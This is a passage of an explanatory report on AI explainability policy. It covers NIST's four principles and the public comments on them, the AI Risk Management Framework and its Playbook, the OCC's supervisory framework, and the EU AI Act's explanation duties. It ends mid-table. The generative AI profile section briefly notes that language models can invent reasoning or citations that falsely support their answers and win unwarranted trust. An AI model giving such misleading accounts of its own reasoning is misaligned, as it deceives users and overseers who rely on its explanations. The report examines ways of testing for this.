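Phillips and colleagues also asked how well people explain their own decisions. People can produce explanations readily, but putting a judgement into words can make it worse. For example, they detect lies more accurately when a test measures their impression indirectly than when they have to state a verdict. Jurors often misunderstand what forensic scientists tell them. In experiments on "choice blindness", people misremember a choice and then give reasons for something they never chose. People are also poor at reporting which facial features they use to recognise someone.

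People do somewhat better on the knowledge limits principle. They often know when they have made a mistake, and an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if questioning and delay have not contaminated the memory. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people meet the principles only to a limited degree and propose human performance as a benchmark for AI. NIST's announcement refers to an "apparent double standard".

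The evidence is a good reason to distrust introspection, though some of it is stronger than the rest. The report cites brain activity that can precede awareness of a decision by up to 10 seconds. This shows that a decision can begin early, but not that the reasons a person later gives are false.

Deriving a benchmark for AI from this evidence is harder. Haga and Vickers objected that the draft gave no metric for comparing people with AI, mixed studies of novices and experts, and did not justify using people as a standard for systems that often aren't meant to imitate them. They recommended cutting the section or comparing AI with people trained to explain complex subjects, such as teachers and journalists. IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional association, called the evidence one-sided. It cited research on legal practice and expert decisions in which people who follow certain practices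 do explain their decisions accurately.

The bank example shows why such practices matter. A clerk who adds up the points on paper can explain a refusal without introspection, because anyone can check the sum. If the bank replaced the clerk with an opaque model, it would lose that check, even if the model's explanations were better than those people give for their hunches. A tester can also run a model thousands of times with one input changed, which nobody can do with a judge. It is therefore reasonable to hold a model's explanations to a higher standard than a person's introspection. The comparison with people is most useful as a warning that a sincere and fluent account may be wrong, and as a reminder that some AI systems replace human judgements that nobody could have explained properly either.

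### What the commenters wanted

NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than 50 submissions, including those from Google, Microsoft, Bank of America and Cynthia Rudin. The harshest came from Robert Hoffman, whose team had designed DARPA's measures. In a brief email, *NIST Draft on Explainability*, Hoffman (2020) called each of the four principles "a myth" and the literature review conceptually out of date.

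Commenters often complained about measurement. IEEE had expected the document to show how to use the principles to evaluate explanations. Haga and Vickers asked what research would make explanation accuracy a usable metric, since even in a small model the apparent importance of a variable can shift when it is correlated with others. If people with long careers also tend to have large savings, two models could make nearly the same predictions while one relied on career length and the other on savings.

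ITI (2020), which represents large technology companies, argued that the principles were "not quantifiable" and that nobody should yet use them to test or certify products, because a certificate could create misplaced confidence. ITI's members had an interest in avoiding certification, but the argument is sound. For instance, a product could get a certificate for following the explanation principle even if its explanation was false.

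NIST accepted some requests and rejected others.

| Draft, 2020 | Comment | Final report, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed to assume that every AI system must be explainable | ITI: many low-risk uses need no explanation | Some systems may not need one |
| "Obligates" systems to supply evidence | ITI: too strong | Supplying evidence is a condition for calling a system explainable |
| Defined an output as the result of a query | Haga and Vickers: does not fit a self-driving car | Outputs include actions |
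| Meaningful if a user understands the explanation and/or finds it useful for a task | Haga and Vickers: reads like a test of user acceptance | Meaningful if the intended recipient understands it |
| Five types of explanation, such as "user benefit" and "owner benefit" | IEEE: overlapping and circular | Purposes and styles, though the abstract still promises five categories |
| Unclear how evaluation methods related to the principles | Haga and Vickers: connect them | Methods sorted by principle |
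| Compared AI with people | IEEE, Haga and Vickers: rewrite or cut | Comparison kept |

The revised meaningful principle is clearer, but its definition no longer includes usefulness. Phillips and colleagues still list task performance as one way to measure meaningfulness, although DARPA's studies showed that people can understand an explanation and then reject it. An organisation could follow the final wording by checking only that readers understand its explanations, not whether they catch more errors.

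Commenters also disagreed with the draft about trust. Haga and Vickers wanted explanations to give users the right amount of trust, which is very little when a system is unreliable, and so did IEEE. The final report still lists increased trust as a benefit of explanation without that condition. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, doubted that explanation was the main influence on trust, and argued in ITIF's *Comments to NIST on Explainable AI* (2020) that accuracy and reliability probably matter more to users.

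Others thought explaining outputs was too narrow. Kwan, of San José State University, pointed out that an output is only as good as the input. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) asked for information about where training data came from and how developers collected it. The final definition of "process" could include such information, but a system can satisfy the explanation principle without it.

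### Broniatowski: mechanism and meaning

In a companion report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argues that explaining an output differs from interpreting it. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, whereas an interpretation tells people what the output means for their goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the software detected an irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

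The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store information both in a precise "verbatim" form and as a "gist", a simple representation of what matters. They usually decide by the gist, and experts rely on it more than novices do. Broniatowski gives the example of programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. A novice who compared only the raw figures would choose a program with 52.4% accuracy over one with 26.7%. An expert would see that the first is barely better than tossing a coin if the two groups are equal in size, and that the second is more informative because reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

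This account suggests that a perfectly accurate explanation can leave people unable to decide. Broniatowski therefore doubts that simple models are automatically interpretable, because a rule list or an equation helps only readers with the expertise to understand it. Similarly, popular post-hoc tools such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, show which inputs influenced an output but leave the reader to work out the mechanism and what it means.

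One problem with interpretations is that someone has to choose the gist. In Broniatowski's medical example, a system estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial. The explanation lists the symptoms and their weights. The interpretation is that the chance of antibiotics helping is "virtually nil", that they may have side effects, and that needless use could harm others. But among 100 such patients, 5 to 10 would have a bacterial infection, and some doctors would not call that virtually nil. Broniatowski acknowledges that an expert might prescribe antibiotics anyway to be safe. The interpretation is easier to act on partly because its designer has already weighed some of the considerations, so readers also need access to the estimated probability.

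The distinction between explanation and interpretation is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a landlord's software rejects an applicant who has no rental history. The lack of rental history serves as the interpretation, because it tells the applicant what to do next, but it also appears in the explanation a human might give for the rejection.

NIST's two reports use "interpretable" differently, although Broniatowski worked on both. Phillips and colleagues call regression equations and decision trees "self-interpretable" because people can read them directly. By Broniatowski's definition, an equation explains an output but is not interpretable until the reader can connect it with a decision. NIST later adopted Broniatowski's distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework.

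The most important claim for measurement is that people differ systematically. Some are better with numbers, and some enjoy working through details while others prefer to trust their intuition. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability can apply to everyone, but that one could be defined for the mix of skills and traits in an intended audience. For example, if 90% of accountants but only 40% of other applicants understand a bank's letter, and accountants make up a tenth of applicants, then 45% of all applicants understand it (9% + 36%). A bank that tested the letter only on its own finance staff would get a much higher figure.

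Such a measure was still being developed four years later. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) set out to create separate psychological measures of the two qualities because people often confuse them.

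## Explainability in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, when the kind of measure Broniatowski wanted did not yet exist. Unlike NIST's four principles, which describe what makes an explanation good, the framework covers how an organisation should manage all the risks of an AI system, and explanation is one item among many.

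NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. At the invented bank, "govern" would include deciding who is responsible for the scoring model, and "map" would include working out who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing the model, and "manage" covers acting on the results, which may include withdrawing it. Each function is broken down into numbered outcomes, and the main one on explanation is Measure 2.9. NIST does not intend the outcomes as a checklist, and an organisation may choose which to use. The online Playbook, which is also voluntary, suggests actions for each outcome.

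### What happened, how and why

The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all the other characteristics, but it gives explainability no such special position. Although NIST considers an accurate but opaque system undesirable, it accepts that some characteristics matter less in some settings and that an organisation may have to trade interpretability against privacy or accuracy. The organisation should make that choice openly and be able to justify it.

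The EU guidelines make explainability a part of transparency, whereas NIST separates transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can answer the question of "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the refused applicant, "what happened" is a score of 20 against a pass mark of 50, and the points table shows "how" the model reached that score. The "why" is that missed payments counted most, and the decision means that the applicant needs 30 more points to pass.

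Under this division, the reason for a particular refusal is a matter of interpretability. NIST writes that an organisation may manage the risk from a lack of explainability by describing how its system functions, in terms suited to the reader's role, knowledge and skill. A supplier could therefore publish a good general description of its model and call the model explainable in NIST's sense, even if it could not explain any single output. A bank that reads "explainable" in the EU's sense would expect the supplier to be able to explain individual outputs too.

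How and why are also hard to separate. "Your three missed payments lowered your score by 45 points" describes both the mechanism and the reason. "Why" covers both the cause of a decision and its meaning for the reader, and an organisation can supply one without the other. For example, a letter that tells the applicant to try a smaller loan makes the refusal meaningful without explaining what caused it.

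### Perceived risk and actual risk

NIST says explainability rests on the assumption that people perceive a system as risky because they cannot make sense of its output or put it in context. This is often true, since an unexplained refusal looks arbitrary even when the rule behind it is sound.

But understanding a system can also make people more worried, with good reason. A doctor who saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective would perceive more risk than one who saw only its accuracy score. A convincing but false explanation makes people less worried without making the system safer.

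Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants. When it gives no reasons, 200 people complain, including 60 of those it wrongly refused, and it corrects those 60 decisions. It then starts sending fluent but false reasons. Complaints fall to 80, only 20 of them from people wrongly refused, and it corrects those 20 decisions. Perceived risk has gone down, but uncorrected mistakes have doubled from 40 to 80.

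NIST also gives reasons for explainability that do not depend on this assumption. Explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, which can reduce actual risk. Still, an organisation that based its goal on this assumption could reasonably conclude that its job was to reassure people.

### How the drafts changed

The assumption dates from NIST's discussion paper *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 2021), which sorted the sources of risk into three groups. The first was technical attributes, such as accuracy, which could be measured automatically against specific thresholds. The second group, which included explainability and interpretability, depended on human judgement. The third was guiding principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, which NIST thought nobody could measure consistently across different fields.

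The paper treated explainability and interpretability as separate attributes. It assumed that people worried about a system's explainability because they lacked technical knowledge, and about its interpretability because they could not work out what its output meant. NIST's first full draft, in March 2022, kept the three groups. The second draft, in August, put the two attributes in one section, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) discussed in its comments. The final framework makes them a single characteristic and keeps only the assumption about the meaning of output.

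Dropping the other assumption was an improvement, because even the engineers who build a neural network often cannot say why it produced a particular output.

The revision also removed a useful part of the definition. In 2021 NIST defined explainability as the user's perception of how a model works, "such as what output may be expected for a given input". That definition suggests testing explainability by showing people some inputs and having them predict the outputs. NIST also identified a risk that people would misjudge how a model operates and be caught out when it behaved differently, which is a separate problem from whether they feel reassured. The final definition is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". An organisation can produce a representation, such as a diagram or a report, without finding out whether anybody can use it.

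NIST also suggested in 2021 that psychological questionnaires could easily measure how many people interpreted an output in each way. Neither the final framework's section on explainability nor the Playbook's advice on Measure 2.9 includes that suggestion.

### Measure 2.9 and the Playbook

Under Measure 2.9, an organisation explains, validates and documents its model and interprets the output within its context, "to inform responsible use and governance". The measure does not specify who should receive the explanation or how good it must be. By contrast, under Measures 2.5 and 2.6, the organisation must demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, and that the remaining safety risk is within the limit it has set.

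The Playbook is much more specific. Its chapter on measurement, *Measure*, first suggests verifying that developers have built the system to produce explainable models, post-hoc explanations and audit logs. It then suggests using inherently explainable approaches "when possible or available". NIST's examples include decision trees, rule-based models, methods that compare a case with similar past cases, and penalised linear models, which discourage large or unnecessary weights. Another is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The bank's table gives 10 points for every year in a job, but an additive model could give fewer points for each extra year after the tenth, and a clerk could still read the effect of each input from a graph.

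This advice restores an idea that the EU's experts dropped when they removed the question about the simplest possible model from their assessment list. However, it has the same weakness as the EU's phrase "to the extent possible", because NIST does not ask developers to show that they tried a readable model or to report how much accuracy they gained by using an opaque one.

NIST warns that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems" and recommends testing them for fidelity, consistency, robustness and interpretability. It also suggests testing them for ambiguity, interactivity and resistance to manipulation. The Playbook does not define these properties, but a bank with an opaque model could base its checks on the meanings researchers usually give them.

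| Property | A possible check |
|---|---|
| Local fidelity | Change the factor named in one applicant's letter and see whether the score moves as the letter implies |
| Global fidelity | Compare the explanation tool's simplified rule with the model's decisions on all applicants |
| Consistency | Run the tool twice on the same file and compare the reasons |
| Robustness | Change a file by a trivial amount and see whether the reasons change |
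| Ambiguity | Look for applicants who fall under two of the tool's rules with opposite results |
| Interactivity | Find out whether applicants can ask what would happen if a detail were different |
| Resistance to manipulation | Build a model that discriminates and try to make the tool report a harmless rule |
| Interpretability | Ask applicants what the letter means for their next application |

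An explanation can fail a robustness check because it is faithful to the model. Suppose the bank's model ignores missed payments once an applicant has 2,000 in savings. Two applicants with savings of 1,990 and 2,010 are almost identical, but a faithful explanation will include missed payments for the first and not for the second. A simple robustness score would count that difference as a fault. The bank has to decide whether faithfulness or robustness matters more, and the Playbook contains no advice on how to choose.

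NIST also suggests testing explanations before deployment with users and other people the system may affect, to learn whether the explanations are "accurate, clear, and understandable". Readers can judge clarity, although DARPA's studies showed that they may overestimate their understanding. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, they cannot judge whether an explanation is accurate. The Playbook's reading list for Measure 2.9 includes a paper by Buçinca and colleagues whose title says that subjective measures "can be misleading" in evaluating explainable AI.

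To keep explanations valid over time, NIST also suggests that organisations test for changes in a model, especially one that keeps adjusting to new data, and decide how often to check that it is still explainable. If the bank retrains its model every month but wrote its refusal letters in January, the letters may describe a rule the model no longer uses. In its advice on security, NIST asks how an organisation will ensure explainability if someone else created the AI. A bank that buys a scoring model may find that its contract doesn't give it access to what it needs to explain the model's decisions.

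### Explanations for the people affected

Measure 2.8 covers the risks associated with transparency and accountability. In the Playbook, NIST suggests testing explanations with operators, end users, decision makers and "decision subjects", the people about whom the system makes decisions. NIST wants these tests to support recourse, a way for people to get wrong decisions corrected. The EU's assessment list had covered only whether users understood the system's decisions. A bank that followed NIST's suggestion would test its refusal letters with loan applicants as well as with its own staff.

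NIST refers to testing explanations "for calibration", which seems to mean fitting them to each audience. The Playbook gives no method for doing this. A bank might show the same refusal to 50 clerks and 50 applicants. It could then ask the clerks whether the model had misread the file and the applicants what they could change. The questions differ because the two groups need the explanation for different purposes.

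The Playbook also suggests recording how often people override the system, how many complaints they make and how the organisation resolves them. These figures come closer to measuring appropriate reliance than any satisfaction survey does, but the number of overrides doesn't show whether they were correct. Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and clerks override 40. If all 40 overrides corrected mistakes, the clerks caught 40% of the errors. If all 40 replaced correct decisions, they caught none and added 40 new ones. The bank therefore also has to find out later whether each override was correct, and the records of resolved complaints can provide some of that information.

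### No common test and no pass mark

Two organisations could follow all this advice and still produce results that are not comparable. Suppose two banks use the same explanation tool on the same model. The tool's simplified rule agrees with the model for 891 of 900 clear-cut applicants (99%) and for 60 of 100 applicants close to the pass mark. One bank tests all 1,000 applicants and reports fidelity of 95.1%. The other tests only the close cases, where explanations matter most, and reports 60%, so its tool appears worse even though the bank was more careful.

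NIST foresaw this problem for accuracy, writing in the same document that organisations should always pair accuracy measurements with clearly defined, realistic test sets and details of the method. The section on explainability has no equivalent sentence, though some of the other outcomes partly make up for this. Under Measure 2.2, test participants should be representative of the relevant population, so the bank should not test its letters only on accountants. Measure 2.1 covers documenting the test sets and metrics. But an organisation has to design such a procedure itself, and NIST sets no minimum number of readers or cases.

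The framework also does not require outside assessment. Measure 1.3 provides for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another department is enough. The organisation consults users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so it decides how much outside scrutiny it needs. Measure 2.13 calls for an evaluation of the testing methods themselves, which the organisation can also do itself.

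These gaps are deliberate. NIST states that people should use judgement in choosing metrics for trustworthiness and "the precise threshold values for those metrics". Measure 1.1 also allows for characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured", as long as the organisation documents them. The Playbook adds that the organisation should justify the omission. A bank could therefore follow Measure 1.1 by documenting that it has not measured whether its explanations are faithful because no accepted method exists.

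An auditor or customer who obtained such a written admission would learn that the bank had never checked its explanations, which a completed EU assessment list might not reveal. But Measure 1.1 does not call for the admission to be published, so the refused applicant may never see it.

### Why NIST chose flexibility

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) gives the main reasons. NIST wanted a single voluntary framework that would cover every sector and type of technology, leave room for innovation and develop along with AI. It planned a catalogue of outcomes and approaches rather than "one-size-fits-all requirements". The October 2021 discussion paper adds a reason specific to explainability, which is hard to measure automatically because it depends on what people perceive.

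NIST's plans for measurement were more ambitious in the concept paper than in the final framework. NIST wrote that the framework should provide common metrics and focus on measurable criteria that show trustworthiness in "testable ways". It also planned "implementation tiers" to help organisations discuss whether their processes and resources were sufficient, but the 2023 framework has no such tiers.

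The ACLU told NIST in September 2022 that explainability and interpretability were important but could not fix a biased system, and that neither the draft framework nor NIST's two earlier reports adequately reflected their limits. It warned that organisations could manipulate explanations in ways that harm the people affected, especially when the organisation that uses a system also writes the explanations. It wanted every explanation to come with ways to correct wrong information, contest a decision, or opt out of the system without penalty.

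NIST's final texts address part of this. The Playbook includes recourse and acknowledges that an explanation may misrepresent a complex system. But the advice to secure development against people who might game the explanations refers to "external manipulation", while the ACLU was concerned about manipulation by the organisation itself. For example, a bank could choose an explanation tool that gave "insufficient savings" as the reason for a decision when the true reason was more embarrassing.

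Like the similar defence of the EU guidelines, NIST's argument about diversity justifies leaving out thresholds, but not the lack of a common way of reporting. NIST could have asked organisations to report which cases they tested, who the readers were, what those readers had to do and how many succeeded, while letting each sector decide what result was good enough. The four principles report had already reviewed suitable tests. If an organisation controls the test, the pass mark and the choice of assessor, its explanations may still be good, but outsiders have little basis for believing that they are good.

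### The generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST published a profile that applies the framework to generative AI. Lack of explainability is not among the twelve risks it covers, but NIST discusses false explanations under "confabulation", its term for confident false output. A language model may invent reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer, which can lead people to trust it when they should not. The four principles report had already listed inaccurate explanations as a risk, but a chatbot can produce them for any question, in the same confident style as its correct answers.

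For Measure 2.9, the profile suggests applying explanation methods and documenting the results. The methods include analysing a model's internal representations of words, tracing which parts of the input most affected the output, building a simpler model that imitates the original, and removing words to see what changes. Testers can also use counterfactual prompts, changing one detail of a request and comparing the answers. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and gives missed payments as its only reason. The tester then removes the missed payments from the file. If the model still recommends refusal but now cites low savings, its first explanation was at best incomplete.

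The profile also adds to the details that an organisation should document, such as how developers fine-tuned the model. It makes the available methods more specific to language models but does not fill the gaps in Measure 2.9. It does not specify how many counterfactual prompts an organisation should try or how often the stated reason must hold up.

### The revision and the critical infrastructure profile

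The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. None of these topics is about explainability, but the revision could affect related advice, such as the Playbook's suggestion under Measure 2.9 to report error rates for different demographic groups. The plan also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and proposed a new DARPA-led research programme on interpretability.

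NIST says on its website that it is revising the 2023 framework and will then update the Playbook. It appears not to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording on explainability is still current.

NIST has begun a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A concept note of 7 April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists explainability among the sector's "stringent requirements", together with deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can repeat a case exactly, which makes the system's explanations easier to test. The note's wording is firmer than that of the framework, which treats explainability as one characteristic to balance against others.

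The note is a plan for a profile and contains no test for explanations. One of its examples is a diagnostic assistant that uses an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components, to provide traceable and auditable rationales for its recommendations. Such a list could show which model and data the assistant relied on, but not why it recommended, for example, shutting down a particular pump.

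The planned profile may matter more for helping infrastructure operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. Sheh and Stanley want it to do this "in an actionable way", and they promise measurable steps. A grid operator could then write into a contract that engineers must be able to identify the cause of nine out of ten false alarms using the system's explanations. The operator would set the threshold, and the supplier would have to meet it even though NIST's guidance is voluntary.

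### A new name for AI

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NIST began updating its communications the next day. The term ordinarily means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the government uses it for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence. Even a small decision tree can be "super intelligence" if it falls within the old definition. By November the term appeared in NIST's technical publications, including a draft report on attacks against machine learning released on the 9th (NIST, 2026).

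The new name does not change what NIST recommends on explainability, but it may confuse readers, because a document on explaining super intelligence could be about a credit score.

### What bank examiners look for

Bank supervision is one test of whether such guidance becomes firmer when a regulator takes up the subject. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks in the United States. In spring 2026 it named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced that the agency had issued a framework on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI, including in credit decisions.

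The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, which are systems that can act on their own. In a footnote, the OCC refers examiners to its separate model risk guidance for other kinds of AI. The invented bank's points table would therefore fall mainly under the model risk guidance, while a language model that read and decided applications would fall under the new framework.

The OCC does not require such a bank to explain its decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies the risk of a use, along with the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC also recognises that the opacity of AI may make an outcome harder to explain. But its framework creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC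 writes that riskier uses "may warrant" stronger controls and more independent validation, and leaves examiners to apply their judgement.

The non-profit group Better Markets objected that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the OCC had not addressed the risk that a model rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

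US credit law already provides much of that guarantee by requiring banks to give accurate reasons, and, as Morrison Foerster notes, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Audits would add more, because a bank that relies on its own explanation tool may not know whether its letters are accurate. An independent auditor with access to the model could find out by testing a sample of them.

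## Explanation duties in EU law after the guidelines

The OCC's framework creates no enforceable duty to explain a decision, but EU law contains several, which come from two regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and mainly regulates the companies that supply and use AI. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators had issued.

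Opacity was one reason for the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was treated unfairly.

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications and scoring people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. If the invented bank replaced its points table with a model bought from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

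### What became of explicability

Recital 27 of the AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines and describes their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Like the guidelines, it places explainability under transparency, saying that transparent systems allow "appropriate traceability and explainability". But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duties of its own, so a refused applicant cannot sue the bank for breaching recital 27.

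The AI Act's binding articles divide the guidelines' single principle into separate duties. Most of them require the provider to inform the deployer or the authorities, and only Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. The Act's list of definitions does not include explainability, interpretability or transparency.

### Article 13: information for the deployer

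Article 13 requires a provider to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

This wording has an advantage over NIST's definition of explainability as a representation of a system's mechanisms, because it depends on what the deployer can do with the information. An authority could test compliance by giving loan officers some of the model's outputs and checking whether they draw the right conclusions. However, the article does not require such a test or specify how many officers would have to succeed.

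The word "interpret" is also ambiguous. Suppose the software company's instructions state that 30% of past applicants with a score of 20 failed to repay. A loan officer can then interpret a score of 20 in NIST's sense, by knowing what it means for a lending decision, but still doesn't know why this applicant scored 20. The software company could argue that it has complied, and the bank could reply that it cannot use the score appropriately without knowing the reasons for it.

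Article 13 sets stricter requirements for reporting accuracy than for describing explanations. In the instructions, providers must state the level of accuracy against which they tested the system and the metrics they used. They must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". A provider whose model offers no explanations might therefore omit this description, but would still have to meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output.

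### Article 14: explanation for human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

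These aims are close to DARPA's idea of appropriate reliance. The word "correctly" also matters, because an officer who believes a false explanation has misinterpreted the output. But the overseers' abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 includes no way to measure them.

Without a measure of oversight, a provider could point to training materials as evidence that its oversight is good. Suppose 40 loan officers attend a course on automation bias and all pass a quiz about it. They then review 50 refusals that the bank knows to be wrong and uphold 45 of them, so they catch only 10% of the errors despite knowing about automation bias. A regulator would have to check the officers' decisions, not just their attendance, to find this failure.

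### Annex IV: the file for the authorities

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must prepare technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex IV. This includes the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. The documentation must also include an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the output.

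Some of this repeats ideas from the 2019 guidelines. The provider must record its decisions about any trade-offs it made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. A company that chose an opaque model because it was more accurate may therefore have to document that choice, although Annex IV doesn't require it to try a readable model first.

The file must also contain signed test reports and the metrics the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with "other relevant requirements". On a broad reading, these include Article 13. The provider would then need a metric for whether deployers can interpret the output, but Annex IV does not name one.

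Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, as they would with ALTAI, the EU expert group's assessment list. ALTAI results are confidential, but authorities can obtain the compliance file on request, and a company that gives them misleading information risks a fine. Applicants who are refused credit have no right to see the file.

### Article 86: an explanation for the affected person

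AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's original proposal gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems. The version that Parliament approved in March 2024 included some, including the right to explanation in Article 86.

*Article 86*, in the online version on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The bank would have to explain whether the score determined the decision or was one factor among several, and what the main grounds for the decision were.

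The right has several conditions:

- The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of output from a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No exception under EU or national law may apply.
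- No other EU law may already provide the same right.

The harm condition depends on the applicant's own view, so they would not have to prove that the refusal caused damage. But they have to ask for the explanation, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer.

"Clear" corresponds to comprehensibility, and "meaningful" probably includes some usefulness. The article doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be accurate or provide a way to check whether it is. Recital 171 adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which a false one could hardly do.

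### How standards are meant to supply the criteria

EU product law often states a general requirement and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. A brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, describes this as the role of standards under the AI Act. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the corresponding requirement. A provider may choose another method, but must then show that the method meets the requirement.

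The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes transparency and human oversight among the areas where the Commission has requested standards. Such a standard could add a measurable test to Article 13. To take an invented example, it might require a provider to show 30 loan officers 20 decisions each, 5 of them wrong, and to demonstrate that the officers together catch at least 60% of the wrong ones with the system's explanations. Two suppliers that ran this test on similar cases could compare their results, which they can't do when Article 13 says only "sufficiently".

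CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional steps they took in October 2025 to try to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the usual final vote.

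By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published, and it covers quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards on transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) as still in development in July. DIN, the German standards body, has since issued a draft of the human oversight standard, dated September, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

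### Tests or definitions?

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives the scope of the transparency draft as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", for organisations in any sector. The requirements could include a test of whether explanations are faithful or whether deployers understand them, or they could cover only which documents a provider must supply. The scope lists no test methods, and a standard for every sector is unlikely to set a single pass mark.

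The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have already published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025. They use this type of document when a subject is still developing. Its scope is to describe methods of explanation and advise which suit the aims of different groups, such as developers, policymakers and end users. It could help the software company choose between a counterfactual and a feature attribution, but it provides no test of whether the chosen explanation is true. Following it also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

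A related standard, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, is a taxonomy of transparency. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2024), it defines different items of information and sets out their relevance to different groups. It should help a supplier and a bank use the same words for the same things, which testing requires.

An earlier guide also avoids setting requirements. AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises a document on explainability throughout a model's life cycle, which is expressly "not a requirements specification". It is meant to give organisations a basis for writing their own requirements.

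Even with a complete set of European standards, the presumption of compliance would cover the requirements for high-risk systems, such as Articles 13 and 14, but not the deployer's duty to explain decisions under Article 86. A bank could buy a system that meets every standard and still have no agreed criterion for judging the letter it sends to a refused applicant.

### When the duties apply

The late standards also delayed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted in July 2026, cites the standards' delay as one reason for its changes.

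| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
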